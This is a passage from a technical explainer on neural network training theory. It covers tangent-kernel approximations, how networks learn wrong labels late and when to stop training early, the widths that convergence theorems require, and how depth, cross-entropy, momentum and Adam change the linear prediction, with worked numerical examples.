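The result depends on having many more parameters than examples. In Montanari and Zhong's simulations, the test error was large when there were about as many parameters as examples. The implicit penalty also doesn't help with parts of the true function that are too complex for the amount of data. In a simulation with 20-dimensional inputs, a fifth of the true function's variance came from a degree-4 polynomial, and the test error stayed clearly above zero even with about 400 examples.

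Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, proved a related result for networks whose kernel changes during training. Label noise in directions along which training makes no progress cannot affect any prediction, because it never moves the parameters. But a kernel matrix without zero eigenvalues has no such directions. For noise that the network does fit, Litman and Guo use a separate argument, in which the random fluctuations of SGD largely cancel while the effects of real structure add up.

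### Predicting learning curves from the data

The average-case theory needs the kernel's eigenfunctions, which usually means computing a large kernel matrix. Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, found a way around this for kernels that depend only on the lengths of two inputs and their dot product, which include the NTK of a fully connected network. They start with the principal components, the directions in which the images vary most. Each eigenfunction is approximately a product of polynomials in these components, and its eigenvalue is approximately

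(a constant for the total degree) × (the variance of each component, raised to its degree)

If two components have variances of 0.1 and 0.01, their product has an eigenvalue of 0.001 times the constant for degree 2. Karkada and colleagues used these eigenvalues and a measurement of how the labels split into such polynomials to predict learning curves on ImageNet, SVHN and CIFAR-5m, a large collection of CIFAR-like images. The approximation assumes that the data are roughly Gaussian. It worked less well on MNIST and tabular data, which are further from Gaussian than more complex photographs.

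They also trained three-layer ReLU networks that learn features, each on a single polynomial. The networks learned the polynomials in the predicted order, but training time grew as 1/√μ, while a linearised network's grows as 1/μ. A polynomial with a hundredth of the eigenvalue therefore took about 10 times as long to learn, instead of 100 times. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) describes a convolutional model that learns its features layer by layer. For telling animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10, the paper's theory predicted the order in which features became learnable and roughly how many images each one needed.

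For language models, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predict how the test loss falls with the number of training tokens P (words or pieces of words). They use two measurements of the text. The correlation between two tokens falls with their distance t as t⁻ᵇ, and the uncertainty about the next token falls towards its minimum with the length t of the preceding context as t⁻ᵃ. Sampling noise hides correlations smaller than about 1/√P, so the model can use context only up to a length of about P^(1/(2b)). The part of the loss that more data can remove should then fall as

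P^(−a/(2b))

This matched the measured curves of GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models on short stories and Wikipedia articles, with no parameters fitted to those curves. The derivation assumes that a model quickly learns to use its context. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for fixed kernels, which would need far too much data as the context grows, and they consider fixed-kernel theories of limited use for language models that learn features.

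## Why are wrong labels learned last, and can training stop before then?

Most large datasets contain some wrong labels. A network trained on such data usually learns the correct labels first and fits the wrong ones later. Before it fits the wrong labels, it predicts the true class even for many of the mislabeled examples. Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) recorded this sequence in *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, using a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels replaced at random. A fixed kernel produces the same sequence, because correct labels lie mostly along directions that are learned quickly, while scattered mistakes lie mostly along directions that are learned slowly.

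### One wrong label in a cluster of five

In the ten-input example, let the labels be +1 on cluster A and −1 on cluster B, then flip one label in A to −1. The average label in A is now 0.6. The four correct labels lie 0.4 above this average, and the wrong one lies 1.6 below it. With η = 0.2, each step leaves 0.08 of the error in the average, which lies along a fast direction, and 0.98 of the error in the deviations, which lie along slow ones. If the outputs start at zero, the output on the wrongly labelled input after k steps is

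0.6 × (1 − 0.08ᵏ) − 1.6 × (1 − 0.98ᵏ)

After two steps the output is 0.596 − 0.063, or about 0.53, which has the same sign as the true label. The output turns negative at step 24, when 0.98ᵏ first falls below 1 − 0.6/1.6 = 0.625. A network stopped at any earlier step gives all ten inputs their true class.

The last column of the table is for a new input close to the wrongly labelled one. The new input has a kernel value of 0.95 with the wrongly labelled input, 0.9 with the rest of cluster A and 0 with cluster B.

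| Steps | Correctly labelled inputs in A | Wrongly labelled input | New input close to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 24 | 0.75 | −0.01 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.95 | −0.79 | −0.10 |
| 223 | 1.00 | −0.98 | −0.20 |

The network gets the new input right at first and wrong from step 68 on. But this error is local. For a new input whose kernel value with each of the five members of A is 0.9, the deviations cancel, and the output stays at 0.59 however long training lasts.

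When two of A's five labels are wrong, the average label is only 0.2, and the network fits the wrong labels from step 10. When three are wrong, it learns the wrong class for the whole cluster at the first step. Larger clusters make the window for stopping longer. With 50 inputs per cluster, the fast eigenvalue rises from 4.6 to 45.1 while the slow one stays at 0.1. The learning rate must then be about ten times smaller. If a fifth of A's labels are wrong, the network fits those labels only from about step 230.

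### A guarantee for clustered inputs

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved a general result of this kind. Their inputs have length 1 and form C clusters of similar size, and each input lies within ε₀ of its cluster's centre. All inputs in a cluster share a true class, but a class may include several clusters. Each class's label is a number between −1 and 1, and the labels of different classes are at least δ apart. In each cluster, at most a fraction ρ of the labels are wrong.

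The network has one hidden layer of m units with a smooth nonlinearity. Only that layer trains, by gradient descent on squared loss, and the output has the NTK scaling. The conditions involve two eigenvalues. Λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of dot products between the cluster centres, and it lies between 1 and C. λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix for the centres, which is small if two centres are hard to tell apart. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the theorem requires:

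| Quantity | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Width | m at least a constant × C²Λ²/λ⁴ |
| Cluster radius | ε₀ at most a constant × δλ²/C² |
| Share of wrong labels | ρ at most δ/8 |
| Learning rate | a constant × C/(nΛ) |
| Stopping time | a constant × Λ/λ steps |

With high probability, the stopped network's output on every training input, including those with wrong labels, is then closer to the number for the input's true class than to the number for any other class. The same holds for new inputs within ε₀ of a centre.

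The required width depends on the number of clusters, not the number of examples, because the network only has to fit the cluster centres. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, δ is 2 and up to a quarter of the labels in each cluster may be wrong. With ten classes spaced evenly between −1 and 1, the limit is just under 3%. It is probably this low largely because the classes are placed along a line, whereas practical classifiers have a separate output for each class.

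The proof splits the residual into the error against the true labels and the corruption. The error lies mostly along a few directions in which the Jacobian is large, while the corruption lies mostly along directions in which the Jacobian is small. If all the inputs in a cluster are identical, the small directions have an eigenvalue of exactly zero, so the network never fits the wrong labels and training doesn't need to stop early.

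Li and colleagues also proved a converse. Suppose two inputs lie within ε₀ of each other and their labels differ by at least δ. To fit both, the network must turn a small difference between inputs into a large difference between outputs. Its weights must therefore move at least a distance of order δ/ε₀ from their random starting values. With many wrong labels, the required distance grows to the order of

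√(ρn/C) × δ/ε₀

In the ten-input example, the formula yᵀK⁻¹y gives the distance the weights must move to fit the labels as 1.5 for the true labels and 5.8 after one is flipped. A network trained on the labels with one flipped has moved only 1.2 if it stops after two steps. Li and colleagues therefore suggest that penalizing distance from the starting weights could serve the same purpose as early stopping.

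Their experiments went well beyond the conditions the theorem covers. They trained a four-layer convolutional network with 4.8 million parameters on 50,000 MNIST digits, after replacing some of the labels with random draws. After 200 epochs, the network had fitted nearly all the given labels and did poorly on test digits. When they stopped training early, its accuracy against the true training labels was still about 100%, even with half the labels replaced, which made about 45% of all the labels wrong.

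In an experiment on CIFAR-10, the Jacobian of a network with about 270,000 parameters, computed on 10,000 images of airplanes and automobiles, had only 10 to 20 singular values larger than a tenth of the largest one. The eigenvalues of K are the squares of these singular values, so nearly all of them were less than a hundredth of the largest eigenvalue. The histogram of singular values looked much the same before and after training, but the kernel may still have changed, because its eigenvectors can rotate while its eigenvalues stay the same.

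The separation was also less clean on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. With 30% of the labels replaced, the losses of correctly and wrongly labelled images formed two nearly separate groups when training stopped early. With 50% replaced, the groups overlapped.

Early learning also occurs in linear classifiers, whose kernel is exactly fixed. Liu and colleagues proved that a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy on two Gaussian clouds goes through the same two stages. At first the residuals are about equally large on all examples, so the correctly labelled majority determines the direction of the gradient. As the classifier learns those examples, their residuals shrink, and the wrongly labelled examples come to dominate the gradient.

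### Wrong labels that are learned early

These results depend on wrong labels being scattered. If annotators give every example in a cluster the same wrong label, the network learns that label as fast as it would learn the correct one. Human mistakes tend to concentrate on particular kinds of input, such as images that resemble another class.

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), a 34-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 memorised human annotators' mistakes more easily than synthetic ones. *NoiseBench* (2024) found a larger difference in named entity recognition, the task of finding names of people, places and organisations in text. Models trained with simulated errors did better on the clean labels than on the noisy ones during the early epochs, but models trained with real errors began fitting the wrong labels immediately. In *AlleNoise* (2024), a text-classification benchmark,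 models memorised real errors more than synthetic ones, even when trained with methods designed to resist label noise.

Early stopping may therefore help less with real errors, as *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019) concluded for labels taken from web image searches. In the same experiments, networks generalised much better with web errors than with synthetic ones, so errors that are hard to avoid learning may also do less harm.

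Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) tested an extreme case in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*. They gave every MNIST training digit a random label from the nine wrong classes. Each label is unpredictable, but it is never the true class, and the network learned this regularity well enough to score 0.5% on the test set, where guessing would give 10%.

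Early stopping can also keep a network from learning labels that are rare but correct. In the ten-input example, the arithmetic is the same whether the −1 in cluster A is a mistake or a genuine exception, so a network stopped at step 2 fails to learn it in either case. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) argues that such exceptions are common because many datasets have a long tail of unusual cases, and that a model may need to memorise them to predict as well as possible. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020) adds that useful rare examples can be statistically indistinguishable from wrongly labelled ones. Stopping early to avoid fitting mistakes may therefore reduce accuracy on unusual cases.

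When clusters overlap, there may be no point at which stopping training avoids fitting the wrong labels. Suppose the kernel value between inputs in A and B is 0.85 instead of 0, close to the 0.9 within each cluster. The direction that separates the clusters then has an eigenvalue of only 0.35, compared with 0.1 for the directions that contain individual mistakes. With one flipped label in A and η = 0.2, the output on that input is negative at every step, so the network never gives it its true class during training.

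Networks can even fit the wrong labels first, as they did in full-batch experiments by Liu and Lu. They suggest that each wrongly labelled example can contribute a larger gradient than a correct one early in training, and they found a wider gap when fewer labels were wrong. Their networks still learned the underlying rule. On modular addition with 80% of the training labels wrong, they kept only the strongest frequency in each hidden unit's weights. The filtered network solved unseen problems almost perfectly, although it had never fitted the correct labels first during training.

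### Choosing when to stop

The usual way to choose a stopping time is to watch accuracy on held-out examples with reliable labels, which may not exist. Toner (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, showed that held-out examples with equally noisy labels are often enough. Suppose there are ten classes and a share r of the labels is wrong, spread evenly over the other nine classes. A network whose true accuracy on new data is A agrees with the noisy held-out labels on an average share of

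(1 − r)A + (r/9)(1 − A)

With r = 0.4, true accuracies of 90% and 80% are measured as 54% and 49% against the noisy labels. The measured accuracy is much too low, but as long as r is below 0.9, it peaks at the same epoch as the true accuracy, apart from sampling error. If the errors follow a pattern that the network can learn, agreement with the noisy labels may keep rising after the true accuracy has started to fall.

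In *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025) choose when to stop training without using held-out examples. Their method, Label Wave, tracks how much the network's predictions on the training set change from epoch to epoch. They found that these changes are usually smallest just before the network starts to fit many wrong labels, so they stop training at that point.

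Baygorrea and Gomes tested a third signal, which is low both when the network is completely unsure and when it is completely certain. In 40 MNIST runs with 20% to 80% of the labels wrong, they stopped training at the signal's peak. On average, this lost 16.3 percentage points less test accuracy than the better of two simple rules, which were training for all 200 epochs and stopping when the training loss levelled off. Stopping at the peak matched established stopping rules with up to 40% wrong labels but did much worse at 60% and above.

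### Training past the stopping point

Stopping early also ends training on the correct labels that the network has not yet learned. Liu and colleagues designed early-learning regularisation to let training continue without fitting the wrong labels. For each example i, the method keeps a target tᵢ, which is a running average of the class probabilities pᵢ that the network has predicted so far:

new tᵢ = β × old tᵢ + (1 − β) × pᵢ

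Here β is a number between 0 and 1. The method then adds a term to the cross-entropy loss:

strength × average over examples of log(1 − pᵢ·tᵢ)

The logarithm falls as the dot product pᵢ·tᵢ rises, so minimising the loss now also pushes the network's predictions to agree with its earlier ones. On a wrongly labelled example, those earlier predictions often favour the true class, and the new term then counteracts the wrong label.

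Suppose there are two classes and an example is labelled with the wrong one. The network gives the true class a probability of 0.8, and the target gives it 0.9. Cross-entropy pushes the output for the true class down with a gradient of size 0.8. The added term, at a strength of 1, pushes it up with a gradient of size 0.49, so the net push is downward, with size 0.31. At strengths above about 1.6, the net push is upward. On correctly labelled examples, the added term keeps contributing to the gradient after the cross-entropy part has almost vanished.

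The method raised test accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 81.9% to 89.2% when 40% of the labels were replaced at random, and from 53.8% to 73.9% when 80% were. Liu and colleagues also tested it on Clothing1M, a set of a million shop photographs with labels taken from the surrounding text. An estimated 38.5% of those labels are wrong. Accuracy rose less there, from 69.1% to 72.9%, perhaps partly because real errors that the network learns early would also end up in the targets.

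### Separate times for learning and memorising

Networks that generate images also learn general structure before they memorise their training images. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. In training, a network learns to predict the noise that was added to real images. A network that does this perfectly on its training set can only reproduce the training images.

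Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained diffusion models on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated face as memorised if it was at least three times closer to one training image than to any other. A network with 4 million parameters produced good new faces after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Memorised faces appeared only after about 300 steps per training image. To get good faces without memorised ones, training could therefore stop between about 100,000 and 300,000 steps with 1,000 images, or between about 100,000 and 3 million steps with 10,000 images.

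Memorisation time still grew in proportion to the number of images when every step used the whole dataset, so the growth is not simply due to each image in a larger dataset coming up less often. Networks with more channels per layer shortened both times by the same factor.

The kernel could change in these experiments, and Bonnaire and colleagues did not measure it. Their theory uses a simpler model, a two-layer network trained on Gaussian data. Its first layer is random and frozen, so its kernel is exactly fixed. With d-dimensional data, n examples and many more hidden units than examples, the kernel has d large eigenvalues and about n smaller ones. The model learns the general structure along the directions with large eigenvalues, in a time that does not depend on n. It memorises along the other directions, which take time proportional to n to fit.

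Averaging the loss over the n examples divides every eigenvalue by n, which gives the ten-input example the same scaling. As the clusters grow, their fast eigenvalues increase in proportion to n, so dividing by n leaves them roughly constant. The slow eigenvalues don't grow, so they shrink like 1/n.

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, found that learning and overfitting happen at separate times in networks whose kernel changes during training. Both layers train, and the output is scaled by the mean-field factor 1/m, where m is the width. Each label depends on one hidden direction in the input, plus noise, and the number of examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters. If the output weights start at order 1, the hidden units turn towards this direction within a time that does not depend on the width.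 Training and test error fall together during this phase. The network fits the noise only after a time of order m, when its output weights have grown to order √m. The test error then rises and the hidden units lose most of their alignment with the relevant direction, which Montanari and Urbani call "feature unlearning".

Most of these results come from an approximate method from statistical physics, whose predictions closely matched simulations of real two-layer networks. Montanari and Urbani also proved that, for bounded nonlinearities, the gap between training and test error stays small until at least a time of order m^(1/4).

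When the labels were pure noise, the training error stayed nearly constant for a long time and then fell quickly to zero. Changes in the kernel may therefore help explain the similar delay that Zhang and colleagues saw on random labels.

Montanari and Urbani also started networks with output weights of order √m, which gives the NTK scaling. The kernel stayed almost fixed only during a short first phase. In that phase, the network learned roughly the best linear approximation to the true function. The first-layer weights then moved a long way without turning towards the relevant direction, and the training error fell while the test error stayed the same. The theorems showing that the kernel stays fixed apply when the width grows and the set of examples does not change. Here the number of examples grows with the width, and the NTK scaling is not enough to keep the kernel fixed.

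## How wide a network, and what kind of training, does the linear prediction need?

The theorems that guarantee a fixed kernel require a width that grows steeply with the number of training examples. For a thousand images, the required width is already far more than any computer could hold. In experiments, however, networks with only a few thousand units per layer followed the linear prediction closely. Most of this discrepancy arises because the proofs have to cover the worst cases. Depth, the loss function and the optimiser also affect how well the prediction works.

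### Where the powers of n come from

For the two-layer ReLU network, Du and colleagues require a width of

m ≥ constant × n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³)

where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel matrix and δ is the chance that unlucky starting weights spoil the guarantee.

The proof first bounds how far each weight vector can move. The starting residual has a length of at most about √(n/δ), so each vector moves a distance of at most order n/(√m λ₀√δ). If every weight vector moves a distance R, each of the n² kernel entries changes by at most about R on average. The proof adds up these changes as if they all reinforced one another, and allowing for unlucky weights contributes a factor of 1/δ. The total, n²R/δ, must stay below a fraction of λ₀, so R can be at most of order δλ₀/n². Keeping the bound on movement below this limit requires √m ≥ constant × n³/(λ₀²δ^(3/2)), or equivalently m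 ≥ constant × n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³).

Much less width, of order (n²/λ₀²) log(n/δ), is enough for the kernel to start close to its infinite-width limit. Nearly all of the required width is needed to keep the kernel close to that limit during training.

Arora and colleagues need even more width, because their theorem predicts the length of the residual at every step to within ε. The errors caused by the moving kernel add up over about 1/(ηλ₀) steps, which leads to

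m ≥ constant × n⁷/(λ₀⁴s²δ⁴ε²)

Here s is the scale of the starting weights. It has to be at most of order εδ/√n to keep the starting outputs small, so the required width is of order n⁸/(λ₀⁴δ⁶ε⁴). With the 10,000 training images used in the experiments, n⁸ alone is 10³². The networks in those experiments had 10,000 hidden units and still fitted true, random and worst-case labels in the predicted order.

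The ten-input example shows how much looser the width requirement is than it needs to be. With the kernel values halved to match the two-layer ReLU network, λ₀ is 0.05, and the limit on each weight vector's movement is 200/√m. The formula yᵀK⁻¹y gives a typical movement of 2.1/√m for one label per cluster and 12.7/√m for the mixed labels. The required width grows with the square of the movement, so using the typical movement would reduce it about 9,000-fold for the first set of labels and 250-fold for the second. The mixed labels would then need about 37 times as much width as one label per cluster.

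### The 2026 audit

The convergence theorem that Zhu checked in Lean has explicit constants, so one can calculate the width it requires. Zhu did this for tanh networks and random inputs on a sphere, with a guarantee that holds with 99% probability:

| Training inputs | Input dimensions | Width to start near the limiting kernel | Width to stay near it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 | 1.8–2.7 × 10⁸ | 2.5–5.4 × 10¹⁵ |
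| 32 | 16 | 3.9–9.0 × 10⁸ | 1.0–5.5 × 10¹⁶ |

The theorem therefore requires more than a thousand trillion hidden units to fit 16 examples. For labels of +1 and −1, the required width grows as n⁴/λ₀⁴, which is lower than Du and colleagues' condition by a factor of n². Because tanh is smooth, the proof can limit the change in every kernel entry, and the whole matrix then changes by at most n times that limit. But λ₀ was only about 0.05 in these examples, so n⁴/λ₀⁴ is already about 10¹⁰ for 16 inputs, and the theorem's constants raise the required width further.

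Writing the proof in Lean showed that the estimate for the starting kernel was looser than necessary. The standard calculation treats each unit's random contribution as if it were always as large as possible. Using the actual variance reduces the estimated width for this step, at a fixed tolerance of 0.3, from about 400,000 units to 8,900 for 16 inputs, and from 1.7 million to 16,800 for 32. Zhu has not yet added this improvement to the full theorem, and it would not lower the figure of 10¹⁵, which comes from the kernel's movement during training.

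Zhu also found that the usual bound on the linearisation error depends on how one measures a change in the parameters. If the measure is the largest change in any one unit, a change of size 1 can move all m units at once, and the bound grows like √m. With Euclidean length, the units have to share a total movement of 1, and the bound shrinks like 1/√m. The growing bound shows only that one method of proof fails, since real training does not move every unit in the most harmful direction.

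### Less width for data with a margin

The required width is far smaller under stronger assumptions about the data. The bound for clustered inputs by Li and colleagues depends on the number of clusters, and the one by Cao and colleagues depends on the smallest eigenvalue among the leading patterns. In *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent*, Ji and Telgarsky (2020) assume that the linearised model can separate the two classes with a margin γ. This means that some parameter change of length 1 pushes the output for every example at least γ towards its correct side. The required width then grows only with powers of log n. Going from a thousand examples to a million doubles log n but multiplies n⁶ by 10¹⁸.

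The required width also grows as 1/γ⁸, so a margin of 0.1 contributes a factor of 10⁸. For random labels, the margin must also shrink as the dataset grows. If the n labels are coin tosses, a parameter change of length 1 in the two-layer ReLU network gives an average product of label and linearized output change of at most 1/√(2n). The margin can be no larger than this on average, which makes the factor 1/γ⁸ at least about 16n⁴. The guarantee therefore holds at modest width for structured labels but not for random ones.

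Ji and Telgarsky prove that the network reaches a low test error. Unlike Arora and colleagues, they don't prove that the loss follows the linearised model's loss at every step, so their theorem doesn't justify using a smaller width in a proof of the rate formula.

### Tests at practical widths

Lee and colleagues compared networks directly with their linearised models. Their main tests were:

| Network | Width | Training data | Training |
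|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 5 hidden layers | 2,048 units | 256 CIFAR-10 images, two classes | Squared loss, full batch |
| Convolutional, 3 hidden layers | 512 channels | 128 CIFAR-10 images, two classes | Squared loss, full batch, momentum |
| Fully connected, 2 hidden layers | 2,048 units | 50,000 MNIST digits | Cross-entropy, batches of 64, momentum |
| Wide residual network | 1,024 channels | 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | Squared loss, batches of 8, momentum |

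The width of a convolutional network is its number of channels, where a channel is the set of outputs that one filter produces across the image. Each network and its linearised model had similar loss curves and similar outputs on individual training and test images. For the fully connected network trained on 256 images, even the paths of individual weights during training closely matched those in the linearised model.

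The difference in outputs on test images shrank as the networks became wider, for all three types of architecture. It grew with the size of the dataset, which Lee and colleagues varied from 32 to 4,096 images for fully connected networks. They concluded that a larger model can offset the effect of a larger dataset. The theorems also suggest this, but they require far wider networks than those in the experiments.

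A network's own starting kernel gave better predictions than the infinite-width kernel. At width m, the two kernels differ by an amount of order 1/√m, whereas training changed the kernel by only about 1/m. With a few thousand units, the random starting weights can therefore cause more error than the kernel's change during training. Computing the kernel from the actual network's starting Jacobian removes the error due to the random weights, but the prediction then applies only to that network.

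Lee and colleagues also tested the infinite-width theory by training 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 tanh units, on 128 examples. For inputs on the line between two training examples, the mean and spread of the networks' outputs followed the theory's predictions throughout training.

These tests show that a network of practical size can train almost linearly, which the theorems alone left in doubt. They do not show that ordinary training settings lead to this behaviour, because they used small learning rates, and either very small datasets, an easy task or a residual network modified to have 1,024 channels in each layer. In 2019, Lee and colleagues took the results to suggest that "a surprising number of realistic neural networks" might train in the linear regime, though they noted that some layers of modern networks might be far from it.

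### Depth relative to width

In a deep network, random deviations from the infinite-width kernel build up from layer to layer. As a simple model, suppose each of L layers multiplies a kernel entry by an independent random factor with an average of 1 and a variance of 1/m. The variance of the product is then

(1 + 1/m)ᴸ − 1 ≈ e^(L/m) − 1

In this model, the value depends on the ratio of depth to width. With 100 units per layer, it is about 0.02 for 2 layers and 1.7 for 100 layers. With 10,000 units per layer, it is only 0.01 for 100 layers.

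In *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) tested whether this ratio also governs convolutional networks. They trained networks to tell airplanes from frogs in 2,048 small CIFAR-10 images, varying the depth from 2 to 32 layers, the number of channels from 16 to 256, and the size of the starting weights. Small weights put a network in the "ordered" regime, where different inputs become more alike from layer to layer, while large weights put it in the "chaotic" regime, where similar inputs drift apart. The "critical" setting lies on the boundary between the two.

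Matveev and colleagues found that, at the start of training, the kernel's random variation grew with the depth-to-width ratio in the critical and chaotic regimes but stayed small in the ordered regime. In the critical regime, sufficiently large networks with the same ratio had nearly the same variation, regardless of their number of channels. In the chaotic regime, the variation also depended on the number of channels.

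They then measured how much training rotated the kernel, using a number that is zero if training scales every entry by the same factor. Rotation generally increased with the depth-to-width ratio in all three regimes. In the ordered regime with 256 channels, it grew about tenfold with depth, although the starting kernel varied little. A kernel that starts close to its infinite-width limit may therefore move away from it during training. Deep networks in this regime are also hard to train, so they may need more steps, which gives the kernel more time to rotate.

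The kernels of convolutional networks also rotated more than those of comparable fully connected networks when the ratio was small. The study covers only one task and one family of networks, but it suggests that width requirements for fully connected networks do not apply directly to convolutional ones.

Depth matters even when the width is infinite. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) studies the infinite-width kernel of a fully connected ReLU network without biases, normalized by its value for two identical inputs. It shows that as depth grows, the normalized kernel tends to 1/4 for any two distinct inputs that do not point in opposite directions, so it gradually stops distinguishing similar inputs from dissimilar ones.

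The values below come from applying their formula to the ten-input example, where inputs are about 13.5 degrees apart within a cluster and 90 degrees apart between clusters. The last column is the eigenvalue for labels of +1 on A and −1 on B, divided by the eigenvalue for differences within a cluster.

| Hidden layers | Kernel within clusters | Kernel between clusters | Ratio of eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
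| 1 | 0.94 | 0.16 | 62 |
| 9 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 8.9 |
| Infinitely many | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 |

In the limit of infinite depth, the network fits every pattern that averages to zero at the same speed, so real and random labels with equal numbers of +1 and −1 would take equally long to fit. The speed gap that a fixed kernel predicts therefore depends on the network's depth as well as on the data.

St-Arnaud and colleagues argue that a deep network can avoid this loss of information if its depth and stopping time suit the dataset. Under their condition, the depth can grow roughly as 1/√(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between two training inputs after the first hidden layer. This is about 6 for inputs 13.5 degrees apart, up to an unspecified constant, and larger for closer inputs. The analysis assumes that the width is far greater than the depth, so it leaves out the random variation that Matveev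 and colleagues measured.

St-Arnaud and colleagues also question whether very wide networks stop learning features. They trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers on text and measured the change in the last hidden layer. The total length of the change was 4.9 with 10,000 units and 10.6 with 30,000. The largest change in a single unit was small, but it rose from 0.096 to 0.138, whereas lazy training predicts that it should shrink with width. These networks may therefore not have been in the lazy regime. In any case, the kernel can stay fixed even if the total change keeps the same length as width grows, because the kernel averages over all the units.

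### Cross-entropy and growing outputs

Training with squared loss ends when the outputs reach the labels, but training with cross-entropy has no such end point. For two classes, the cross-entropy loss on an example with label y and output f is log(1 + e^(−yf)), which keeps falling as yf grows. So a network that classifies every training example correctly can always lower its loss by making its outputs larger.

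Take a single example with label 1, a fixed kernel value K and a starting output of 0. The time needed to reach an output f, measured as the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, is

(f + e^f − 1)/K

The output takes about 152/K to reach 5 and about 22,000/K to reach 10. It grows slowly but never stops growing, and the parameters of the linearised model have to move in proportion to it. The tangent approximation is accurate only near the starting parameters, so a network of any finite width will leave the linear regime if training continues for long enough. Doubling the final output doubles the distance each weight vector moves, and the network has to be about four times as wide to bring that distance back to what it was.

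Lee and colleagues found that the outputs of a fully connected tanh network and its linearised model grew apart late in training, especially if they had already separated before the steady growth began. The separation came later in wider networks. A sufficiently wide network can therefore classify its training set correctly before the linear prediction fails.

Cross-entropy also changes the rate formula, even when the kernel stays fixed. Near an output of zero, the derivative of the loss is approximately (f − 2y)/4, so training starts as it would with squared loss, labels of ±2 and a quarter of the learning rate. As the outputs grow, the derivative stops being a linear function of f, and the outputs' components along the kernel's eigenvectors no longer evolve independently. Lee and colleagues had to solve the equations numerically.

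### Momentum and minibatches

Momentum adds a fraction β of the previous step to each new one. In the linearised model with squared loss, this leaves the eigenvectors unchanged, and each piece of the residual still evolves independently:

c(k+1) = (1 − ηλ + β) c(k) − β c(k−1)

Momentum can, however, change the rates a great deal. With the common choice β = 0.9, directions with ηλ far below 0.0026 shrink about ten times as fast as without momentum. Directions with ηλ above 0.0026, but within the limit for stable training, oscillate and shrink by about 5% per step, whatever their eigenvalue.

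In the ten-input example with η = 0.2, ηλ is above this value in both the fast and the slow directions. With momentum, the error falls below 1% and stays there after 89 steps with one label per cluster, and after 80 steps with mixed labels. Without momentum, it took 2 and 223 steps. The large gap returns if the learning rate is small enough to put every ηλ below 0.0026. Momentum can therefore change how training times compare even when the kernel and the labels stay the same.

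Minibatches have a milder effect at small learning rates. For the two-example kernel with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), labels of 1 and 1, and η = 0.1, a full-batch step changes the residual from (−1, −1) to (−0.70, −0.70). A step on the first example alone gives (−0.80, −0.90), and a step on the second then gives (−0.71, −0.72). Training on one example at a time moves a little of the error into the slow direction (1, −1), but overall progress is almost the same.

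If the batches are random and independent, and their gradients are scaled to equal the full-batch gradient on average, the average residual of the linearised model follows the full-batch formula exactly. Individual runs vary around this average, which raises the average squared error. The variation disappears as the model fits its labels, because each example's gradient is proportional to its residual.

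### Why Adam has a different kernel

Adam, a widely used optimiser, gives each parameter its own step size. It keeps a running average of the parameter's gradient and another of the squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If these divisors stay roughly constant for a while, and we ignore the averaging of the gradient, each step changes the residual r by −ηJDJᵀr, where D is the diagonal matrix of the divisors' reciprocals. The kernel matrix is therefore JDJᵀ instead of JJᵀ, and it generally has different eigenvectors and eigenvalues.

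A model with three parameters can show the effect. Suppose the derivatives of its two outputs are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), so that the first parameter affects both outputs and each of the others affects one. The matrix JJᵀ then has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Adam's first step moves every parameter with a nonzero gradient by almost exactly η, because Adam divides each gradient by its own size, which gives +1 or −1.

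| Labels | Change in each output, gradient descent | Change in each output, Adam's first step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 3η towards its label | 2η towards its label |
| 1 and −1 | η towards its label | η towards its label |

Adam reduces the advantage of the first pair of labels from threefold to twofold, because the shared parameter's gradient is twice as large as the others' and Adam removes that difference.

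The divisors also depend on the residual, and therefore on the labels. Real and random labels can produce different kernels from the same network and images, which cannot happen with gradient descent in the linear regime. The eigenvalues of JJᵀ no longer give the training speeds, although the network may still stay close to its linearised model if the learning rate shrinks like 1/√m, because each weight then moves very little.

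### Three kinds of agreement

A claim that the linearised model "describes" a network can mean that the model predicts the network's loss curve, makes the same predictions on new inputs, or learns patterns in the same order. Each of these can be true without the others.

The training loss depends only on the kernel values between training inputs, so a match between training curves, like the one Marreddy and Liu found, does not test the kernel values between training inputs and new ones. Predictions on new inputs also depend on those values. Lee and colleagues compared outputs on individual test images, so their evidence is stronger on this point.

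Final predictions can also match when the loss curves differ. Multiplying every kernel value of a linearised model by four leaves its final predictions, k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y, unchanged because the factor cancels, but training takes about a quarter of the time. Some of Matveev and colleagues' convolutional networks came close to this case. When the depth-to-width ratio was small, their kernels changed substantially in overall size but rotated little.

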